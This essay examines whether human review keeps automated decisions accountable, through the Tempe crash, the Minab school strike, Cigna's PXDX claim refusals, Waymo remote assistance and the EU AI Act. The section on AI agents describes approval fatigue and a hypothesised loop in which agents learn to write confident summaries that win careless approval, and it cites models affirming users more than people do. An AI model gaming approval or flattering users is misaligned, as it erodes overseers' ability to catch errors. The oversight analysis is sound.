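Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

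This looks like a moral crumple zone, because the person with the least power over the design took the criminal blame. But it differs from Elish's clearest examples because the operator could have braked if she had been watching the road, and she presumably knew that watching it was her job. In van de Poel and Sand's terms, she probably had enough control to be blameworthy. Her guilt still leaves open the NTSB's questions about why the car depended on one person's attention.

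The NTSB's findings and the prosecution also differed because the two institutions have different powers. The NTSB can investigate an organisation in detail, but it issues recommendations and cannot punish anyone. To seek punishment, a prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a crime. Uber therefore had to explain itself to the NTSB but did not have to defend its decisions in a criminal court. Its head of system safety even served in the group that examined the vehicle's operation, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*.

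### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that investigates civilian deaths in war, counted at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded, though other counts vary.

US forces chose many of their targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from different sources and recommends what to attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose AI model Claude was part of Maven at the time, said that a human still made the final decision.

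Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review gave Bloomberg the fullest account of what went wrong. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the three failures they described: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on Maven.

The bad intelligence was years old. US databases listed the compound as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the neighbouring base by about 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the people who planned the strike never received the note.

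A human reviewer had noted the discrepancy seven years earlier. The failure was in the institutional layer, because nobody had made sure that such a remark would reach the people choosing targets.

Three sources told CNN that officers had also ignored more recent, repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for reasons of "expediency", even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). The military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said that this pace left less time for confirmation. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. Nobody from that team or its counterparts elsewhere in the Pentagon reviewed the site before the strike.

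#### What is not known about the AI's part

Bloomberg's sources said some users expected Maven to point out outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why. The system took in the site along with other candidates and returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes, where it had once taken hours.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, however, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that a technical check was possible but missing, though it does not prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

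Other sources put the responsibility entirely on people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes the early speculation about AI as wrong. The accounts are only partly compatible. Officers can rely too much on a program that works exactly as its maker intended, but if the platform already contained alerts about old intelligence, as CNN's sources said, the main problem was that people ignored a warning. The problem was closer to automation bias if Maven gave no warning and users therefore assumed the data was current. The alerts and Maven's recommendations may have come from different parts of the targeting process, but no published account settles this.

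It is also unclear how much Maven's recommendation mattered. The site was in the database before the software processed it, so officers might have attacked it without AI. Nobody outside the investigation knows what the person who approved the strike saw on the screen, or how long they looked. Claude's role is unclear too. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Amodei said in June that he did not know what part it had played in the strike on the school (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

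#### Who has demanded an account

More than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to the defense secretary in March to ask what role AI had played in identifying the site. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that lawmakers demanded in July that the Pentagon publish its findings. Investigators had submitted findings to Central Command in April. According to Egypt Independent, an official explained the later delay by telling CNN that the failures went back years and involved many layers.

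In conclusions published on 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence to recklessness. Its account differs somewhat from Bloomberg's. The mission said the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

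The mission's report is not legally binding, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is much lower than a criminal conviction requires. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, and the administration had already withdrawn the United States from the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

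The Pentagon had still not released its own findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Nobody is publicly known to have faced consequences. The Pentagon's conduct is in question, and it also holds most of the evidence. Verdiesen saw the same weakness in the Dutch armed forces' supervision of their own targeting.

### Did the reviewer or the forum make the difference?

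| Case | Human check | Main forum | Known consequences | Layers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | None for many findings, some staff involvement in others | State court | Refunds and a $20 million settlement | Human and institutional |
| Robodebt | Largely removed | Royal Commission | Refunds, compensation and corruption findings against two officials | Human and institutional |
| Tempe | One operator in the car | NTSB and a criminal court | Probation for the operator | Technical, human and institutional |
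| Minab | Officers made the final decision | UN mission, Congress | None made public | Human and institutional, possibly technical |

More human review did not bring more accountability in these cases. Robodebt had the least human checking but produced the fullest public explanation. People made the final decision to attack the school in Minab but have so far explained very little in public. In Tempe, having an operator gave prosecutors someone to charge, which is a narrow form of accountability.

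The power of the forum is a better guide to who had to explain themselves. The Royal Commission could demand documents and question witnesses in public. The NTSB had access to the car's data and to the company. The UN mission could judge the strike on Minab but could not make the Pentagon hand over its files. The Michigan court was somewhere in between. It gave claimants a way to get money from the state, but because the case settled, nobody had to explain the whole affair at a trial.

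Consequences are harder to predict from the forum. The Royal Commission exposed Robodebt in great detail, yet nobody went to prison for it. The NTSB identified Uber's failings but could not punish them. In Australia and Arizona, different institutions supplied different parts of accountability as Bovens defines it. A forum that investigates well may therefore need another that can act on its findings.

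This comparison risks circular reasoning. If a forum counts as strong because it obtained an explanation, strong forums will always appear to produce explanations. To avoid this, strength has to be defined by features the forum had beforehand, such as the power to compel evidence or independence from the people under investigation. Even then, other differences could explain the results. The Royal Commission was investigating decisions made under a previous government, which its successor had little political reason to protect. The Pentagon is investigating a strike from a recent war, and much of the evidence is secret. The Minab case is also less than a year old, whereas the Michigan claimants waited more than eight years for their settlement to become final.

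These four cases were chosen because they became notorious, so they leave out the errors that reviewers quietly corrected and the harms that never reached a forum. One counterexample is enough to show that a human presence does not guarantee accountability, but the cases cannot show how much reviewers usually help, or that a powerful forum would have worked equally well elsewhere.

A better test would compare similar decisions, some with a reviewer and some without, that came before the same forum. Michigan comes closest, because one agency made fraud findings both with and without staff involvement and later re-examined both kinds. The findings with staff involvement were wrong less often, but the agency announced the same remedy, a refund, when it reversed either kind.

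## Can human review keep up with automated decisions?

A person can check every decision of a system that makes a few dozen a day. Many automated systems make far more than that, and some act faster than anyone can respond. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of what full review would require and achieve.

### A hundred thousand decisions a day

Suppose a national benefits agency makes 100,000 automated decisions a day and wants a person to check each one. A check takes six minutes, and a reviewer can manage six hours of careful checking a day. The checks would take 10,000 hours a day, so the agency would need about 1,667 reviewers, not counting managers or cover for holidays and illness.

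Suppose also that 1% of the machine's decisions are wrong, and that reviewers spot 60% of the errors but overturn 2% of the correct decisions. These rates are invented for illustration. Real rates vary widely between tasks, and organisations often do not know their own.

The reviewers would correct 600 of the day's 1,000 errors and miss 400. They would also change 1,980 correct machine decisions to wrong ones. The agency would employ 1,667 people and end the day with 2,380 wrong decisions instead of 1,000.

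The reason is that correct decisions outnumber errors by 99 to one, so even a low rate of wrongful reversal does a lot of damage. If *p* is the machine's error rate, *d* the share of errors that reviewers spot and *w* the share of correct decisions that they overturn, review reduces the number of errors only when

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *w*

With the agency's reviewers, this requires the machine to be wrong more than 3.2% of the time. If the machine were wrong 1% of the time, the reviewers would have to overturn fewer than about 0.6% of its correct decisions.

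This sum counts all errors equally, which is often unreasonable. When the decision is to stop a benefit, a missed error leaves a family without money it is entitled to, while a wrongful reversal keeps the agency paying someone who does not qualify. If a missed error is ten times as harmful, the 600 corrections outweigh the 1,980 wrongful reversals by about three to one. The case for full review therefore depends on both how accurate the reviewers are and which mistakes people consider worse. The agency could also review only the decisions that go against claimants. If those make up a tenth of the total, 167 reviewers would be enough.

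### Choosing what to review

With 167 reviewers, the agency can check 10,000 decisions of any kind each day. It could pick them at random or target cases that are more likely to be wrong, such as those with two identical wage entries. The table assumes that a targeted selection contains 70% of the errors.

| What people review | Reviewers | Errors corrected | Wrongful reversals | Wrong decisions left |
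|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Every decision | 1,667 | 600 | 1,980 | 2,380 |
| A random 10% | 167 | 60 | 198 | 1,138 |
| A selected 10% | 167 | 420 | 186 | 766 |

Reviewing the selected cases corrects seven times as many errors as reviewing the random sample, for the same cost. It is also the only kind of review in the table that leaves fewer wrong decisions than no review, because the decision is wrong in 7% of the selected cases, above the 3.2% threshold.

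Selection leaves the other 90,000 decisions unreviewed, and they still contain 300 errors. Software can help choose the cases, but that software needs oversight too. If it consistently misses one type of error, reviewers will never see that type. The agency can guard against this by also checking a random sample of the unselected cases.

### What a random sample can find

A random sample corrects few errors directly, but it is good at exposing a fault that affects many people. Imagine that a software update makes the agency's program count some employers' wage reports twice, and that this affects *k* claimants. Reviewers check a share *s* of all decisions at random and recognise the fault in a share *d* of the affected cases they see. Each affected case then has a chance of *s* × *d* of revealing the fault, and the chance that at least one does so is

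1 − (1 − *sd*)ᵏ

With a 1% sample, a detection rate of 60% and 500 affected claimants, the chance of detecting the fault at least once is 1 − 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%. The sample contains 1,000 decisions a day, which 17 reviewers can check. If the fault affects only 50 people, the chance falls to 26%, and the agency would need a 10% sample to restore it to about 95%.

The same sample is unlikely to help any particular claimant. Each of the 500 has a 0.6% chance that a reviewer will correct their case, so reviewers correct three cases on average. The other 497 claimants depend on the agency to trace the fault, find everyone it affected and reopen their cases. If affected cases arrive one after another, the fault will have harmed an average of 167 people by the time a reviewer first recognises it. Random sampling is therefore suited to detecting faults that repeat, but it cannot replace individual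 review where each person has a right to it.

The formula is also optimistic in assuming that one recognised error is enough to make the agency look for a pattern. If managers look for one only after three recognised errors, the chance of discovering the fault drops from 95% to about 58%. The formula also assumes that reviewers can recognise the fault. For an error built into the method, such as Michigan's wage averaging, *d* may be close to zero, and a bigger sample would hardly help.

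### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

An organisation that cannot spend six minutes on each case may keep its reviewers but give them less time. The US health insurer Cigna appears to have done this to an extreme degree with its PXDX system, which ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described in 2023 using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") software flags claims that do not match the company's list of tests and treatments accepted for particular illnesses. Company doctors then sign the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

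Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At six minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 30,000 hours, enough to keep nearly 120 doctors busy for the two months. One doctor refused 121,000 claims.

Cigna refused so many claims partly because refusing them had become cheap. According to former executives, a conventional refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying small claims was cheaper. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test that it had been paying for without review to the PXDX list. It estimated that this would let it refuse over 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, and it added the test. If a doctor had needed to read each file, the cost might well have wiped out the saving, and Cigna would have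 had little reason to refuse the claims.

Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in one patient, himself a doctor. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Few patients go this far, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal a PXDX refusal.

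Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't keep anyone from getting care, because it operates after treatment. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PXDX is an "algorithm".

Patients filed that lawsuit in California in July 2023. Under their insurance plans, a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, since they operated the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this argument. The judge held that the plain language of the plans does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, on the patients' account, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request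 cannot even oversee the algorithm. On a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume the patients' allegations are true, so the order does not establish what Cigna did.

The judge also dismissed all six patients' direct claims for unpaid benefits because they had not pointed to specific enough terms in their plans. Three of them could not challenge PXDX either. Cigna submitted a sworn statement that the system had not handled their claims, since Cigna had not sent them the letter that follows a PXDX refusal. The patients suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of the system, but they had no evidence. People who cannot find out how an organisation reached a decision may be unable to bring that decision before a forum.

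The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides said Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed 29 October as the deadline for the patients' request to represent a wider class. Another class action over PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

### Laws that require a clinician's decision

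The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted in May that the US Congress had not yet passed significant legislation on AI in healthcare, but many states had. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes a California law, in effect since January 2025, that allows only a competent licensed physician or other licensed provider to make the final decision on medical necessity. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more state laws. The laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama are already in force, those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on 1 January 2027, and the one in Illinois takes effect a year later. The American Medical Association describes earlier laws in Nebraska and Texas, and Fox News reports on one in Arizona.

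These laws require different things of the doctor, so a signature after 1.2 seconds would come closer to satisfying some of them than others.

| What the law requires | States | Would a 1.2-second signature comply? |
|---|---|---|
| AI must not be the only basis for a refusal | Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Nebraska | An insurer could argue that the doctor's approval is a second basis |
| A clinician must make the decision | California, Washington | Doubtful, given the ruling against Cigna |
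| The reviewer must use independent medical judgement | Arizona, Utah | Very unlikely |
| An automated system must not make a refusal "wholly or partly" | Texas | No, if the software determined the refusal |

Colorado's law is stronger than its place in the table suggests, because it also requires a qualified professional to review refusals and requires insurers to base AI-assisted decisions on the patient's own medical history. Alabama similarly expects decisions to reflect the patient's circumstances. A doctor would struggle to meet either requirement without opening the patient's file.

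Enforcing any of these laws requires evidence of how doctors spend their time. Cigna had some of this evidence because it sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases each had handled. Even a regulator with little medical knowledge who saw that one doctor had refused about 60,000 claims in a month could doubt that the doctor had judged each one independently.

### One remote worker for 43 cars

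Nobody can approve each movement of a driverless car before it happens, so companies reserve human help for difficult moments. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains how the largest US operator does this. In February, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any given time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. When the software cannot choose an action with confidence, the car sends them a query, and they reply with advice that the software can reject. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. Their role is close to the one that Feng and colleagues call the approver.

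Waymo's cars were providing more than 400,000 rides a week at the time. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes of human attention per ride. Whether this is enough depends on how often the cars need help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven companies how often their cars do, and all seven refused to answer. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he has asked the federal road-safety agency to investigate.

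The average workload also understates how many people are needed at the busiest moments. If each of 3,000 cars sent one question an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, 25 people could handle the work. If every car sent five questions an hour, Waymo would need 125 people and would have only 70. These rates are invented, but Waymo had a real surge in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions without working lights on the Saturday. They also sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Thousands of cars with the same software can all hesitate at once, whereas human drivers each hesitate for their own reasons. A company with enough staff for an ordinary day may therefore have too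 few in an emergency.

Even a prompt answer can be wrong. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and asked remote assistance whether the bus had active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had been right to stop, so the worker in effect overturned a correct decision. The companies had assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it.

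### What can happen before a person acts

Waymo reports a median one-way connection delay of about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. This does not include the time a person needs to look at the scene, understand it and answer. A car travelling at 17 miles an hour covers about two metres in 250 milliseconds, but 38 metres if a worker takes five seconds to reply.

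A Waymo car was travelling at that speed in Santa Monica when it braked and struck a child, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB states that a remote worker called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. The worker could not have prevented the collision by answering a question. When events happen this fast, people can influence the outcome only through what they did beforehand, such as designing the brakes, testing the software and setting the car's speed near schools.

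Several companies also rely on an automatic fallback. If a car cannot reach its remote staff in time, it typically pulls over and waits. Markey's office objects that a car in a situation where it needs help may not be able to find a safe place to stop on its own. No federal standard specifies how much delay is acceptable, so each company decides for itself.

Stopping a system also takes time. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Harm starts with the fault, so the full delay also includes the time people take to notice the problem and decide what to do. The imaginary benefits agency makes about 70 decisions a minute if it works around the clock, so a 35-second stop would let through about 40 more. If staff first need ten minutes to notice the fault and agree to stop, about 700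 decisions will already have gone out. Faster detection would therefore help the agency much more than a faster stop.

An organization can give people more time to review automated decisions by delaying their effects. A program may decide in a millisecond to stop a family's benefit, but the agency can wait three days before stopping payments, which gives a clerk time to review the decision and the family time to object. A bank can similarly hold an unusual transfer, and a company can cap an agent's hourly spending. These measures do not help when the effect has to be immediate, as with a car's brakes, or when nobody can reverse it, as with a missile.

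### Agents that keep asking for permission

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can present one person with more decisions than they can review carefully. Many agents request permission before they run a command, change a file or send a message. If a hypothetical agent makes 120 requests in a working day and each takes 30 seconds to judge properly, its user spends an hour on them. Someone who runs five such agents spends five hours, and might start to click "approve" without reading.

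Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this approval fatigue and argue that current agents make good oversight harder. They say someone has to watch an agent as it works, because developers cannot test every possible sequence of actions in advance and people who check only the final output miss errors. This job usually falls to the user, who is also trying to get something done. The agent produces plans, reasoning and exchanges with other software faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts. One study cited in the paper found that experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

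*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of automated systems wears down the attention, judgement and expertise that a supervisor needs. It is a position paper and does not test this claim with an experiment of its own. Some of the supporting evidence comes from users' descriptions of their own experience and from early studies, and the evidence on lasting skill loss is mixed. The claim that supervisors tire during a long session is easier to accept, since people already tire of monitoring far simpler machines.

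The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that an agent has done well, and may train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that write summaries this way. Those summaries would make careless approval more likely and further distort the training, even if nobody intended it. The paper presents the loop as a risk and does not show that it has occurred, but developers could look for it by comparing approvals with independent checks of the same work.

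#### Fewer and better requests

Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies, some for the companies that build agents and others for the organisations that use them. Several would reduce the number of requests:

- **Limits on what needs approval.** The organisation specifies which actions an agent may take by itself, so that users see only those that require judgement.
- **Review in batches.** The agent finishes a meaningful unit of work and shows all the changes together.
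- **Automatic checks.** Software verifies whatever does not need human judgement before a person looks at the rest.

The benefits agency gained from selection for the same reason. If a user sees 12 important requests instead of 120 mixed ones, a larger share will deserve a refusal, and the user will have time to read them. The risk is also the same, because the user will never see a harmful action that the limits wrongly allow.

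Reviewing an agent's changes to one program in a batch can help a person understand them, because the changes are related. Cigna's doctors also approved refusals in batches, but the patients were unrelated, so seeing the cases together gave the doctors no information about any individual. A user can still approve a hundred related changes without reading them, as quickly as a hundred unrelated claims.

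Other remedies deliberately slow the user down. An agent could prompt users to state what evidence would change their minds, or offer several courses of action instead of one to accept or reject. Users could also record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, although this did not help the doctors who judged heart sounds in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment. These measures take time, so an organisation can use them only for the few decisions that matter most.

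A third group of remedies concerns the reviewer's working conditions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and an end to productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They would also separate the person who approves an agent's work from anyone who benefits from its approval. This separation is feasible in a bank or a hospital, but hardly for someone who uses an agent alone.

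Organisations could also monitor the reviewers. If reviewers spend steadily less time on each request while their approval rate stays the same, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise, they may no longer be reviewing the requests. An insurer whose reviews took 1.2 seconds would have had a clear warning if it had tracked review times and approval rates. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure.

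#### Will the problem go away?

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people assess the results a search engine returns, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions, which requires following its plan as it unfolds. This difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot learn to follow such plans. Mitchell and colleagues' stronger point is that agents are changing quickly, so habits that suit this year's agent may not suit the next.

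Others expect better explanations and activity logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but point out that users seldom study every detail and that an explanation can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. Clearer logs also do not help reviewers who lack the time to read them.

The most ambitious objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that they no longer need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that developers have not shown this, and that training on human preferences reproduces the raters' weaknesses. Even without perfect alignment, more reliable agents would weaken the case for approving every step. As an agent's error rate falls, a user eventually refuses more correct actions than mistaken ones, and the remaining errors are harder to spot because they are rare. Requiring approval would then be justified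 only for actions whose consequences are severe enough to accept some unnecessary refusals, such as deleting a database or transferring a large sum.

Commercial incentives may discourage even this limited review. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. A company that adds well-placed interruptions to its agent could lose customers to a competitor whose agent runs without them.

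## How can oversight be organised beyond the individual reviewer?

When reviewers have too many cases or too little information, an organisation can shift some oversight to other people and other times. Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks governments should generally do this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, which people mostly cannot do. The policies also make flawed algorithms look safe, so agencies adopt them more readily, and agencies and suppliers can shift the blame to frontline staff.

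Green does not want to abolish reviewers. He wants agencies to prove that a proposed arrangement works before they rely on it:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. It has to consider how much discretion the decision requires and how far anyone can trust the algorithm.
2. If the agency proposes human oversight, it presents evidence that this oversight works. If there is no such evidence, it runs an experiment with people and the algorithm working together.
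3. The agency submits both justifications to democratic public review and may not use the algorithm without approval. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they acquire surveillance technology.

Once the algorithm is in use, the agency keeps track of how often staff override it.

A welfare agency that wants to use software to rank claims by their likelihood of fraud could first give its investigators 200 closed cases with known outcomes, half with the software's ranking and half without. If investigators clear fewer innocent claimants when they see a high rank, the agency has evidence against using the ranking.

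### Cost, delay and weak public bodies

Such experiments cost money. If 30 investigators each spend two days on the closed cases, the agency loses 60 working days, and a small town may not have 30 investigators. But Michigan's unemployment agency refunded more than $20.8 million after its fraud software wrongly accused thousands of people, and a two-month trial would have cost far less. Most software never causes a scandal on that scale, so the cost is easiest to justify for high-consequence decisions.

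A harder objection to council approval is that it could cause delay. Suppliers update software often, and an approval for one version may not fit the next. If every update needed a vote, an agency might postpone fixing a known fault. The council could avoid this by defining in advance which changes require a new vote, such as any change to who loses a benefit.

The third objection is that public bodies may lack the capacity to judge what an agency tells them. A council without technical staff could approve whatever the supplier recommends. The EU has had trouble building this capacity even though the law requires it. In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, EU lawmakers acknowledge that member states were late in setting up the bodies that govern and assess AI, and that this made compliance harder than expected.

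The evidence Green asks for is also scarce. Wilson and colleagues still want to survey practitioners on how often they overrule AI at work. These objections weaken Green's demand for a vote more than his demand for evidence, because a vote adds little unless the voters can understand the evidence and are prepared to vote no.

### Institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, accepts that institutions should carry more of the burden and asks how to design them. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies partly because they build distrust into their institutions, through elections, courts and the separation of powers. Laux argues that organisations should likewise design overseers' jobs on the assumption that overseers may lack skill or have bad incentives.

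*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates overseers whose judgement forms part of a decision, such as a doctor who weighs an AI's diagnosis, from those who can only correct a decision later, such as an auditor. Baum and Laux base their classification of human involvement on this difference because they find the usual talk of people in or on the loop "vexingly ambiguous".

Laux condenses Sztompka's ideas into six principles. The organisation justifies its oversight, preferably by testing how well overseers perform. Auditors serve limited terms, so they have less reason to please a client in the hope of being rehired. Groups, rather than individuals, make some decisions. No institution has a monopoly on oversight. People can appeal or sue when oversight fails. The organisation publishes how its oversight works, including whether the overseers themselves use AI.

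These principles can conflict. For example, an auditor who leaves after three years takes that experience with them. Laux expects the principles to improve incentives more reliably than competence, which is a serious limit if reviewers fail mainly because the task is too hard.

The case for groups also depends on their size. The AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches, but Laux points out that a pair is too small to gain much from pooling judgements. If each person is right 80% of the time and they judge independently, a majority of three is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases, whereas two people who disagree have no majority. The gain disappears if the second and third people follow the first.

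### The people around the reviewer

Laux's groups work best when their members do not influence one another, whereas Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that reviewers need to talk to other people more. She draws on research by the organisational scholars Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law depends on networks of interaction. On this view, how well a caseworker oversees an AI depends on her relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people her decisions affect, so her skill can change when she moves to another office.

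Banks fears that AI will weaken the ties between colleagues. A precise-looking risk score or a fluent summary may discourage a professional from asking for a second opinion, and someone who works with agreeable software may become less willing to accept criticism. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the more affirming models. Professionals and developers also need each other, since professionals know what the data means in practice and developers know how the model uses it.

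Her essay is theoretical and does not test whether more conversation improves oversight. The study of agreeable models is also weak evidence about risk scores, because a risk score does not involve flattery. But the mechanism is plausible. Suppose three clerks each correct a benefit claim in which an employer's wages appear twice. If they have lunch together, they may discover that all three claims involve the same employer, and the agency can then look for other claims with the same error.

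Reviewers can judge a case independently and still confer if they each record their own judgement before discussing it. Agreement between those judgements is then meaningful because the reviewers have not influenced each other on that case, and the discussion can still reveal a pattern.

### Before a system goes live

The AI Act gives institutions several ways to get the information they need. Article 27 requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. This requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, what could go wrong, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* also requires them to send the results to the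 market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

An assessment can reveal that nobody has planned for complaints, or that a tool will mostly affect people who cannot read the letters it sends. It can also become a form that staff fill in after the city has signed the contract. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes non-binding advice that Alessandro Mantelero wrote for the European Commission's research directorate in May 2026. Mantelero warns that existing data protection assessments give little coverage to other rights. He rates the risk to each right separately on four levels and does not average the ratings, so that a severe risk to equal treatment is not hidden by a low risk to privacy.

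Article 27 is much weaker than Green's proposal because the regulator only receives the results and does not have to approve them. But *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the article sets a minimum and leaves member states free to require stricter scrutiny of public bodies.

Public registers let outsiders, such as journalists or tenants' associations, find out that a system exists. Patients who suspected Cigna of using its claims software on them had no way to find this out. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, public authorities must register themselves, the high-risk system and its purpose in an EU database, and may not use an unregistered system, with exceptions for some critical infrastructure.

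But an entry gives little information about how often the system is wrong. A register of high-risk AI would probably also leave out simpler programs, such as the one that stopped a family's housing benefit.

### While a system runs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Logs let the deployer, and later a regulator or court, reconstruct what the software received and produced. Without them, whoever decides an appeal may have only the accounts of the person and the agency to rely on.

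Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, people had to answer questions about jobs they had left years before, and someone who contests a decision in the seventh month could find that the agency has deleted the record. Software logs also contain little information about the reviewer. The Act specifically requires a record of who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, an agency could log every score and still not know whether a reviewer had considered it.

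Article 72 requires the provider to monitor its product after sale. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this monitoring as everything providers do to gather and review experience of a system's use, so they can correct the system when necessary. A provider with 30 cities as customers might notice a fault that appears only twice in each city. But it depends on those cities for data and has a commercial reason not to search too thoroughly for faults.

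Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the regulator, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The regulator can then warn other regulators before the same fault causes harm elsewhere.

The definition of "serious" covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A benefit system that discriminated against foreign claimants would qualify, but one that wrongly stopped a family's payment might not, unless the mistake also breached such a law or made someone seriously ill.

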